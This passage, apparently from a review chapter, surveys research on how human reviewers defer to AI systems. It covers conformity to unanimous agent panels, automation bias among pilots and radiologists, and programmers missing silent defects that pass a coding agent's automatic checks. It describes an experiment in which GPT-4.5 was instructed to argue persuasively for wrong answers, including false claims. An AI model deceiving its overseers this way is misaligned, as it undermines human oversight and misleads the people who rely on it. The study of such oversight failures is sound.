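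The experiments with panels of AI advisers suggested the opposite, since people there seemed to treat agreement mainly as evidence. So did a discussion experiment that compared factual questions with questions of value, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, by Soohwan Lee and Kyungho Lee. They had 127 people in Britain and the United States each discuss one question of each kind with three GPT-4o agents in a group chat. Participants reported an opinion, from −50 to +50, and their confidence in it, from 0 to 100. They did so at the start and again around each of four rounds of discussion. Each person was in one of three conditions:

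- Majority: all three agents opposed the participant throughout.
- Minority: one agent opposed the participant and the other two agreed with the participant.
- Diffusion: the discussion began with one opponent, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and most when all three agents disagreed with them from the start. The change was 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations larger than in the diffusion condition, depending on the round. Opinions changed least in the minority condition. A constant majority also raised people's confidence quickly. On questions of value, opinions moved about 7 points less than on factual questions, and the differences between conditions were smaller and less consistent.

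Lee and Lee suggest that people relied more on social cues when judging whether something was true than when stating a preference. This is reasonable, because several agents that agree on a fact may have information that the participant lacks. If they agree that one policy is better, they may only have different priorities from the participant, and most people see no reason to adopt an AI system's priorities.

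However, this experiment did not hold the arguments constant. Three agents argued against the participant in the majority condition and only one did in the minority condition, so participants probably read more counterarguments in the former. Some of the extra movement may have come from those arguments and not from the agents' agreement. The experiment also had no condition with a single agent, so the results can't show that three agents persuade more than one.

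#### Why the two experiments differ

The choice of topics could explain much of the disagreement. The number of agents did not matter when the topic was whether to allow self-driving cars, which is partly a question of how to weigh convenience against risk. Opinions did shift on whether video games cause violence, which is closer to a question of fact. With only one topic of each kind, this could be a coincidence, but it is what we would expect if people treat agreement as evidence on factual questions.

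The questionnaire may also have been too imprecise to detect informational conformity. Participants could agree with one item, "My decision was influenced by the opinion of the agent(s)", whether they had given in to pressure or learned something. People also don't always notice what influences them. In Shiomi and Hagita's experiment, participants followed six robots more often than they followed two, but didn't report being more influenced.

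So the lack of a difference in these ratings is weak evidence against informational conformity. Whether a payment change can charge a customer twice is a factual question, so the programmer's situation is more like the factual discussions. The results on pressure still matter, because a person can believe that the agents are probably right and also dislike being the only one who disagrees.

People do not always resist AI on questions of value. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia a series of moral dilemmas. Some participants answered on a video call with six confederates who all gave the same answer, chosen to go against what most people think right. Others heard one supposed AI system give the answers, either alone or with a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. (The AI was really a set of recordings.)

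The AI that gave reasons had clearly more influence than the one that did not (a difference of 0.8 standard deviations), and almost as much as the six people. A few sentences of justification may therefore sway someone about as much as a unanimous group does. This makes it hard to predict how a reviewer would respond to four agents that each explain their verdict, since both the explanations and the agreement could have an effect.

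### Agents that come round one by one

The diffusion condition shows how people may respond when they can watch agents withdraw their objections, instead of seeing only the final verdicts.

On factual questions, this kind of gradual convergence raised participants' confidence later than a constant majority did, but the rise lasted. By the end, confidence was about 0.8 standard deviations higher than in the minority condition. Lee and Lee think that participants experienced the agents' changes of side as accumulating evidence. An agent that switches sides appears to have found the other side's case convincing, so its agreement may seem more impressive than that of an agent that was on that side all along.

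That impression is right only if the agent changed its mind for a good reason, such as finding an error in its own reasoning. Language models sometimes copy the majority, and in that case the agent's new verdict gives the reviewer no new evidence.

The reported averages do not show which view participants had become more confident in. Some may have adopted the agents' view, while others may have defended their own and become surer of it. People in this condition faced three united opponents only in the last round, which may be why their opinions changed less than those of people who faced three from the beginning. In Asch's experiment, errors rose almost to their usual level after an ally defected, but his subjects had many more trials in which to give way.

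#### Suspicion of coordination

In their written answers, participants who found the agents repetitive, scripted or unresponsive often said they felt the agents were coordinating to pressure them, and that this made them hold to their view. Some dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and took the lone dissenter more seriously because it seemed more independent. When an agent switched sides without explanation, some suspected that it was following the others or that someone had staged the change.

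Lee and Lee drew these themes from open-ended answers, which do not show how common the suspicion was or how much it changed opinions. They sorted the accounts into three patterns, in which participants became firmer in their original view, moved towards the agents, or went back and forth. People who became firmer often described checking the agents' claims, so part of their resistance may have come from careful thought rather than irritation.

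Suspicion is an unreliable safeguard even when it leads a reviewer to resist the agents. Resistance would help when the agents are all wrong, but a reviewer who felt pushed could also reject a correct verdict. Suspicion also depends on how the agents sound. Four agents that run on the same model but differ in tone and writing style might arouse less suspicion than four that repeat each other's phrases. A company that made its agents more pleasant to talk to could remove the one cue that made reviewers wary.

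### Changing the share of agents in a group

Agents can also influence people without trying to persuade them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, used a game in which players gradually settle on a shared way of describing a picture. Each group had 24 players, each either a person or an agent. In each of 40 rounds, the game paired players at random, and both players in a pair wrote a sentence about the same tangram, an abstract figure made of geometric pieces. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were. Human players earned more money for higher scores.

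The players knew that some partners might be AI, but not how many or which ones. The table shows how similar in meaning the players' descriptions were in the last round, where 1 means identical. It also shows whether people or agents had moved further towards the other group's original way of describing the figure.

| People | Agents | Similarity of final descriptions | Who moved further |
|---|---|---|---|
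| 24 | 0 | 0.70 | – |
| 21 | 3 | 0.75 | Agents, though possibly by chance |
| 16 | 8 | 0.53 | People |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 | People |
| 6 | 18 | 0.73 | People |

Chen and colleagues describe three outcomes, depending on the share of agents in the group. When there were only a few agents, they adapted to the people around them and helped the group agree. When agents made up a third or half of the group, neither side adapted fully, so agreement was weaker than among people alone. When agents made up three quarters, the group agreed strongly again but used the agents' style of language, listing triangles and squares, whereas groups led by people used words such as "rabbit" and "sit".

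The agents had two advantages. They all ran on the same model, so their descriptions were already alike before the game began, and they changed their descriptions less than people did. In a group that was one third agents, when the researchers told the agents to stick to their own wording, agreement weakened further but the agents had more influence over which ideas survived. Agents told to imitate their partners had less influence. A smaller, weaker model that was less consistent from round to round did not disrupt the group in the same way, with a final similarity of 0.73 instead of 0.53.

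The paper reports that agents making up a third of the group contributed 60.7% of the final vocabulary. The formula for that figure already adjusts for group size, so 50% would mean that agents contributed in proportion to their numbers. The agents therefore contributed more than their share, but by less than a comparison of 60.7% with 33.3% suggests.

#### Resisting and then yielding

After the game, each person reviewed nine of their own exchanges, guessed whether the partner had been a person or an AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. In groups where at most half the members were agents, people were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. In the group where three quarters were agents, this reluctance disappeared and even reversed. People were also more willing to adopt a description that was close to the group's average,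 which Chen and colleagues interpret as conformity pressure.

They summarise this by saying that people initially resist AI partners and gradually yield. However, the experiment compared groups with different shares of agents, not the same people at different times, and the group with the most agents had only six people. The experiment therefore suggests that people yield when heavily outnumbered, but it does not show that a reviewer's resistance would wear down over weeks of working with the same panel.

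Yielding was also a good strategy in this game, because players earned more when they matched their partner. Someone in the group with 18 agents had a 78% chance of meeting an agent in the next round, compared with 13% for someone in the group with three. People in the group with 18 agents agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three, which suggests that some of them went along without being convinced.

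The experiment measures shared wording, not error detection. The picture had no correct description, so adopting the agents' version could not be a mistake. A reviewer, unlike the participants, is not trying to match the panel. The result most relevant to oversight is that people could end up writing what the agents wrote while privately agreeing with it less. If a reviewer did the same, the company would learn little from the approval about what the reviewer thinks.

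The description game also had only one group of 24 at each share of agents. A group that happens to include a few stubborn players may settle on a description more slowly whatever the agents do, so the dip in the middle could be smaller or larger in other groups. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) studied how players choose between routes and had eight groups of 20 players at each of three shares of agents, which gives a much better idea of how much groups vary. Repeating the description game with several groups at each share would show whether the three regimes are real.

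### When the reviewer has human company

A colleague with the same doubts might help a reviewer resist a panel of AI agents, as an ally did in Asch's experiments. But colleagues can exert pressure too. Hertz and colleagues varied the ratio of people to computers in a group across five levels. On a social task, participants conformed more as the number of people in the group rose. On an analytical task, where computers may seem to have more expertise, participants conformed more overall, and the ratio made no detectable difference.

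This is to be expected if people pay attention to who is likely to know the answer. It suggests that replacing some of the AI systems on a panel with people would not make an analytical verdict easier to resist. Code review is an analytical task, so a reviewer might find it about as hard to contradict four agreeing systems as two systems and two colleagues who agree. The experiment varied who was in the majority but not whether anyone dissented from it, so it can't show what happens when the colleagues take the reviewer's side.

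#### Groups that decide together

Several people may also share the decision. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared 93 people working alone with 92 groups of two or three. Participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, with advice from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool used in several US states. Group members discussed each case in a chatroom and had to reach a unanimous decision. Everyone had already done practice cases that showed how often the tool was wrong.

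Groups followed the AI more than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong:

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong AI advice | 47% | 32% |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 37% | 24% |
| Final decisions correct | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. In signal detection terms, these averages imply that discussion hardly changed people's ability to tell good advice from bad (d′ was 0.26 for individuals and 0.24 for groups) but made them less ready to overrule the AI (the criterion rose from 0.20 to 0.59). Neither individuals nor groups were good at judging the advice, so the result may not hold for reviewers who can recognise errors.

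Judging from the chat logs, groups may have deferred more because of how members used the AI's prediction. Some opened the discussion with it, and others cited it to support their own view. When members could not agree, they sometimes adopted the AI's prediction. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

This use of the AI as a tiebreaker could explain most of the difference. Suppose group members judged independently and each followed the AI as often as people working alone did. Suppose also that groups of three followed their majority, while groups of two went with the AI whenever their members disagreed. With the mix of groups in the experiment, they would have followed wrong advice 65% of the time and correct advice 77% of the time. The actual figures were 68% and 76%. The match doesn't prove that groups decided this way, but it shows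 that a group can defer to AI more than individuals do without its members trusting AI more. Having to agree, with the AI's answer always available as a compromise, could be enough.

The same thing could happen if two programmers had to agree before blocking a release. The one who suspected a double charge would have to convince the other, and they could easily settle the argument by deferring to the four passes. If either programmer could block the release alone, they wouldn't need a tiebreaker, but false alarms would block more releases.

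People who correctly rejected wrong advice were more confident when they had decided as a group, with an average rating of 4.09 out of 5 compared with 3.81 for individuals. A reviewer might find it easier to defend an objection with a colleague's support. Groups whose members weighed the facts of a case differently relied less on the AI than groups of like-minded people, but they were not clearly more accurate.

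#### Expert teams with two AI teammates

Skilled people who know their AI systems' weaknesses may do much better. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams. Each team had up to three people and chose two AI agents from a pool of 16, whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. On one type of question, the people first agreed on an answer without help. They then saw each agent's answer, explanation and confidence, and could discuss whether to change their answer.

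The teams rarely dropped a correct answer for a wrong AI suggestion. Gor and colleagues put this overreliance at 1.7%. Several things could explain why this result is so different from that of the groups in the COMPAS experiment. The players were experts, cared about winning, had already committed to an answer, and had seen the agents make some absurd mistakes. For example, one agent was 90% confident that a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat referred to Willy Wonka, when the answer was Christ. The 1.7% figure also includes questions on which one of the two agents supported the team's correct answer, so it does not estimate how teams respond when every agent gives the same wrong answer.

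An agent that agreed with the people could do harm too. When a team's first answer was wrong and one agent repeated it, the team failed to adopt the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time. An agent's agreement made people more likely to keep their answer even when it was wrong, especially in stronger teams. In code review, an AI system that shared a programmer's mistaken suspicion could similarly make the programmer less likely to accept correct verdicts from the others.

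When the people and an agent disagreed, picking the answer by the agent's stated confidence did barely better than chance. Explanations were more useful, and teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues in the question. For a reviewer, "the bank ignores repeated requests, as the documentation states" would be more useful than "93% confident", because the reviewer can check the claim.

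Teams also improved with practice, and their share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 18% over the tournament. They quickly found out whether an answer was right, but reviewers often do not.

#### A teammate that argues

Adding an AI agent that disagrees might reduce the pressure to conform. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) tested such agents in online groups of three, with 905 human participants in total. Some groups were entirely human, while others contained one or two AI agents that either encouraged their teammates or challenged them. Participants were not told that any teammates were AI, and they correctly identified only 31% of the agents.

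A single challenging agent lowered psychological safety, people's sense that they could speak up without embarrassment, by about 0.7 standard deviations. It also lowered the quality of the discussion, as rated from the transcripts. Only one task, ranking items by how useful they would be for surviving in the cold, had an expert solution. On that task, though, people with a human teammate and one challenging agent improved about 0.9 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. The agents made no clear difference to performance on the ethical and creative tasks.

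An argument can improve people's judgment while making the group less pleasant, so a company that chose its review tools by user satisfaction might remove the agent that helped most. The benefit was not clear when one person faced two challenging agents. That comparison included only 29 people on the survival task, but the criticism may have helped partly because a human teammate was present.

Unlike a review team, these groups also didn't know which member was the AI. A programmer who knows that an objection comes from software might find it less threatening but also easier to ignore. The timing of the objection may matter too. In a product development task, *It Depends on the Timing* (2023) found that teams made better decisions when a chatbot shared important information in the first half of their discussion rather than the second. If an agent raises the double charge after the programmer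 and a colleague have agreed to approve the release, it may be too late to change their minds.

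## Automation bias when there is only one machine

People also miss errors when they work with a single machine and have no group to yield to. If the programmer would have approved the faulty payment change after one pass, the other three passes did no extra harm. To know what a panel adds, we need to know how often people defer to one system.

### Omission and commission errors

Much of the early research on automation bias concerned aviation, where computers had taken over a growing share of cockpit monitoring. Skitka's NASA report *Automation*, on experiments carried out with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, distinguishes two kinds of error. A person makes an omission error by failing to notice a problem that the machine did not flag, and a commission error by following a wrong instruction from the machine, either without checking it or despite contrary information.

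An AI reviewer that wrongly approves a code change can cause both omission and commission errors. The programmer may overlook the faulty line because the reviewer didn't flag it, and may accept the change because the reviewer said to approve it.

In one of the experiments, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever the plane passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but the map and gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

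Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it didn't announce (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They could have avoided all of these errors by looking at another part of the same screen.

The aid still improved performance overall, because it was usually right. Students with it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it.

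Overestimating the aid doesn't explain these errors, because students thought on average that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. So a reviewer who says that an AI system is unreliable may still rely on it. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions did make fewer errors, perhaps because checking the gauges both reveals the aid's mistakes and prevents the student's own. Students who said that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

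### Two people watching one machine

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used the same simulator to test whether a second person guards against automation bias. They compared 48 students who worked alone with 48 crews of two. In each crew, the pilot flew and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the map and gauges, and also did multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

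The experiment also varied training and prompts. Some participants learned only that they could check the aid's instructions, while others learned that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

Crews and people working alone did not differ significantly in how many errors they made. Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions.

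If two people each missed 31% of unannounced events independently, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time, or 0.6 events out of six. The experiment was large enough to detect a benefit of that size, though it could have missed a smaller one. Either the co-pilots watched less carefully than someone working alone, or they noticed problems and did not get the pilot to act. Skitka cites earlier research on social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort as part of a group. In one study, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at detecting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone.

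Only the training about the two kinds of error reduced how often participants followed wrong instructions. Those who received it followed 2.59 on average, compared with 3.31 for those who learned that they must verify and 3.84 for those who learned only that they could. That is a useful reduction, but they still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The training did not reduce omission errors, and the "Verify" prompt had no detectable effect on either kind of error. Noticing an unannounced event requires watching everything all the time, without an instruction to prompt a check.

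The participants were students with a few minutes of practice, so professional crews might behave differently. However, a related NASA experiment also found automation bias in pilots flying in pairs, though it had no solo pilots for comparison.

### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain these errors mainly in terms of attention. Someone with several things to do has to divide their attention, and a machine that is usually right seems to need little of it. Neglecting the machine normally has no bad consequences, so the person learns to check it even less and is not looking when it finally makes a mistake. A person may also look at information that contradicts the machine without taking it in.

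Their review found automation bias in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals. They concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. The crew experiment is consistent with this if "prevent" means eliminate, since training reduced commission errors but did not eliminate them.

People may not know they failed to look. In a 1998 experiment with airline-style cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots sometimes remembered seeing cues they had expected but that had not appeared. Asking the programmer afterwards whether they read the faulty function may therefore be unreliable.

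In the same experiment, the researchers tried to make pilots accountable, but this did not significantly affect performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

Eye tracking measures attention more directly. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten experienced readers from the English breast screening programme examine 60 mammograms (breast X-rays), first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included many cases the AI got wrong. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI.

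Readers' eyes also settled on fewer points per second in these cases, 0.44 instead of 0.47. This decline of about 6% seems too small to explain a 32-point fall in detection. The overall rate doesn't show whether readers looked at the cancer itself. They may have missed it, or they may have looked at it and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

The results for healthy women are harder to explain as simple obedience. On the 14 normal mammograms that the AI wrongly flagged, readers correctly gave the all-clear 39% of the time with the AI and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one example in which six of ten readers wrongly marked an area when working alone, but only two did when the AI displayed three marks with suspicion scores of 10% to 35%. Such low scores may have reassured them. More generally, readers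 became less willing to call a case suspicious whether the AI had missed a cancer or raised a false alarm. Because everyone read the cases without AI first, practice could also explain part of the change.

### How much expertise helps

In a larger effect from a similar task, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system a good record, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists chose the correct category:

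| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did best, but even they were right less than half the time. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the gap between the columns combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice, and it can't show how many of these mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also cautions that the experiment measured responses to a simulated system, so the figures may not carry over to clinics.

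Expertise can protect people completely from automation bias in some tasks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers responded when an AI marked harmless features of blood vessels in the brain as possible aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without the AI but only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. Experts can check a false mark more easily than the absence of a mark because they know where to look. This may be why they did well here, while experienced mammogram readers did badly on the cancers that the AI missed.

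Other estimates are lower. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes a study from Milan in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one, and in 29 they corrected their own mistake.

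The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right or agreed with the expert. It is therefore not directly comparable with the Milan figure, and it is only weak evidence of how often experts switched when they were right and the AI was wrong. Time pressure did not make these switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker, or absent, in studies where experts did tasks like those in their jobs. Several of the studies with stronger effects used online workers who had no stake in the result. But many of those studies also involved predicting the future, which is hard for anyone, so the survey can't show whether expertise or task difficulty explains the difference.

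#### A trial with a language model

Radiology software usually marks an image or gives a score, whereas a language model can also give reasons for a wrong answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of how doctors respond to such errors. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. One group had access to error-free advice, and the other to advice in which the researchers had planted serious errors.

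In the newsletter *AI-Rx*, Patel reports average diagnostic scores of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so if the whole loss came from those cases, scores on them fell by about 23 points on average. This is a large effect, given that the doctors did not have to read the advice and had learned to question it.

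The trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference may reflect help the first group got from it. The result still matters for a company that plans to rely on a training course, because doctors who knew about AI's weaknesses did clearly worse when its advice was wrong. The trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without the course.

### When rejecting the machine takes more work

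Approving something is often easier than objecting to it. The programmer might be able to approve the payment change with one click but have to write a report to block it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such extra work on 2,784 people in the United States. The task was much closer to oversight than those in the adviser experiments, because participants checked an answer that a machine had supposedly produced.

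Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. With each table came a figure, attributed to an AI, for a particular year and type of emission. Participants marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the errors themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that language models make on this task. They randomly varied three things:

- whether participants who marked a figure as incorrect also had to type in the right one
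- whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would receive a bonus of £0.75.

The researchers measured performance on the other seven tables, of which four had a wrong figure.

Participants who had to type in a correction missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference was not clear in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants.

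The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of the evidence on AI risks, cites this experiment to show that people correct fewer AI errors when doing so takes effort. This is true but incomplete, because the extra work made people more reluctant to object in general, much as seeing agreement did in the car-price experiment by Mishra and colleagues. For payment software, where a missed fault does far more harm than a false alarm, having fewer false alarms would not make up for missing more faults. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge whether the AI is right and another group correct the cases the first group flags.

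The type of error mattered much more than the extra work. Participants caught 82% of errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those with a figure from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of those they could spot only by applying the definitions in the instructions. Even a hurried reviewer can easily compare two numbers, but a double charge that depends on how a bank handles repeated requests is more like the errors that required applying definitions.

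Neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three figures made a clear difference. Starting with three errors in a row may have reduced trust in the system less than expected because participants did not learn whether their answers were right, and some probably never noticed the errors.

People with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors. This does not show that sceptics always make better reviewers, because more than half of the figures that counted towards the results were wrong, which favours suspicion. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the sceptics' extra false alarms might have outweighed the errors they caught. The attitude results also come from fewer than half of the participants, because the rest had not taken the survey that measured attitudes.

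### Feedback on who was right

People could in principle learn from experience how far to trust a machine. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with four experiments on conversations about science, logic and probability. Participants first answered 30 questions alone, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first experiment, with 123 participants, the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to make false claims. For each participant, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. After each conversation, participants learned the correct answer.

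In the first conversation, before it had any track record, the adviser persuaded most of the people it disagreed with. The adviser that was always right persuaded 80% of them, rising to 95% by the fourth conversation. The one that was always wrong persuaded 56%, falling to 35%.

Even so, 61% of participants who had seen the adviser give four wrong answers in a row accepted its answer in the fifth conversation. The rate rose from 35% in the fourth because the last question was one the participant had been very unsure about. Taking advice is sensible when you can't answer a question yourself, but this adviser had been wrong every time, and with only two possible answers, that was a good reason to choose the one it didn't give.

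Participants showed no sign that they could judge the arguments themselves. In the final conversation, the adviser succeeded 82% of the time when arguing for a false answer and 76% when arguing for a true one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants' accuracy on these questions was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it, but their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

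The second experiment was the same except that participants never learned the correct answers, and they no longer distinguished good advisers from bad. In their summary of the series, Jones and colleagues report that with feedback, helpful advisers, which were always right, persuaded people 67% of the time, while unhelpful advisers, which were always wrong, persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

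These advisers were trying to persuade, whereas most AI reviewers are not instructed to defend a wrong verdict. But human reviewers get little of the feedback that helped. If the programmer blocks a sound change, its author will probably complain within the hour, but if the programmer approves a faulty one, customers may not notice the double charge for weeks, and nobody may trace it to the review. A human reviewer in this position hears mostly about the times they should have trusted the machine, which could teach them to trust it too much.

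### Rejecting good advice

People also often reject correct advice. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who received no feedback resisted an always-correct adviser 62% of the time. In Dratsch's experiment, radiologists miscategorized about a fifth of the mammograms for which the machine's suggestion was correct, so they must have departed from it. The inexperienced radiologists did this about as often as they chose the right category when the suggestion was wrong, so departing from the suggestion did not reliably help them.

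One table in Beck's experiment came with a correct figure, but only someone familiar with the accounting rules would know it was right. Just 21% of participants accepted it. Beck and colleagues also cite 2015 research by Dietvorst and others, which found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms outperform humans.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave some doctors access to GPT-4 while others used conventional resources. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that access to the model did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. A later trial found a modest improvement on patient care tasks.

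The same person can accept bad advice and reject good advice, because both mistakes come from being unable to tell good advice from bad. Making reviewers more suspicious therefore replaces one mistake with the other unless it also makes them check the advice more carefully.

### Telling conformity apart from not looking

A reviewer may approve a unanimous error because four systems agreed, or because the reviewer would have accepted any single system's verdict without checking. Students followed 65% of the wrong instructions from a single flight aid. An experiment that found the same rate with a panel could not show whether the panel's agreement had any effect unless it also tested people with one machine.

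Experiments need to show reviewers the same wrong verdict on the same case, randomly assigning each reviewer to see it attributed to either one AI or several. Random assignment would rule out the differences between unanimous and split cases that complicated Tsuchiya and Baba's results. The comments should also stay the same, whether they all come from one system or are divided among several, as in the discussions that Song and colleagues ran.

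Two additions would make the experiment more informative. Some reviewers should see no AI verdict at all, to show how many faults people find unaided. And the software should record whether reviewers open the faulty file. Here are some hypothetical results for 100 reviewers in each condition, all examining the same faulty change. The last two rows show alternative results for the panel:

| Condition | Open the faulty file | Reject the change | Rejections among those who open it |
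|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| One AI passes it | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| Four AIs pass it, first possibility | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Four AIs pass it, second possibility | 43 | 30 | 70% |

A single AI reduces rejections by 18 here, and adding the other three systems reduces them by 12 more. The further drop could have two explanations. Reviewers may open the file as often as with one AI but object less once they have seen it, as we would expect if they were conforming. Or they may object as readily as before once they have seen the file, but fewer of them open it. In that case, the agreement of the four systems still causes the drop, but by making automation bias worse.

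Reviewers can open a file without reading it, and the mammogram readers' detection rate fell sharply while their eye movements changed only slightly. Asking reviewers for a private judgment before they see any verdict would give clearer evidence of what they had noticed. But it would also force them to look, so only some reviewers should be asked for one.

The experiment also needs changes without faults, to measure false overrides. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 40% would take about 390 decisions on faulty changes in each condition, and more if each reviewer made several of them. The car-price experiment by Mishra and colleagues came close to this design, but it used only one model, and its participants were not checking work they were responsible for.

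## Studies of people supervising working agents

Most experiments so far gave people advice rather than finished work to check. Researchers have begun to study oversight directly. They mostly study programmers, because many programmers now use coding agents and researchers can often establish whether a program is correct.

### Defects that pass the automatic checks

The experiment closest to the programmer's situation is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). Its 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote a function, and participants could then read it, edit it, run it or question the agent about it. They also had to run a set of automatic checks, which the code had to pass before they could move on. The instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functionality. Each participant encountered three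 situations twice:

- The agent's code was correct and passed the checks.
- The code had a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case but still passed the checks.
- The code had a visible failure, so the checks failed and a comment explained the problem.

In one task, a function meant to calculate a member's balance ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not necessarily reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

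Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The table shows how far they got:

| What participants did | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They resolved the other two without a targeted test, one of them by reading the code directly.

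Participants rarely approved the code without looking at it. In 23 cases they checked only in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five more, the evidence was on the screen but they did not realise what it meant. A company that judged reviewers by how much they clicked and tested would have counted most of these failed reviews as careful.

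After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they resolved one. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator of whether they had caught a defect, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough for the one they caught.

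Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. They ran extra checks about as often as before but were better at recognising what the checks revealed. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but feedback also helped people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

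#### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

Participants resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 (9%) that were separated from the failure by a correct task. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly makes people more alert and that a single success can relax them again.

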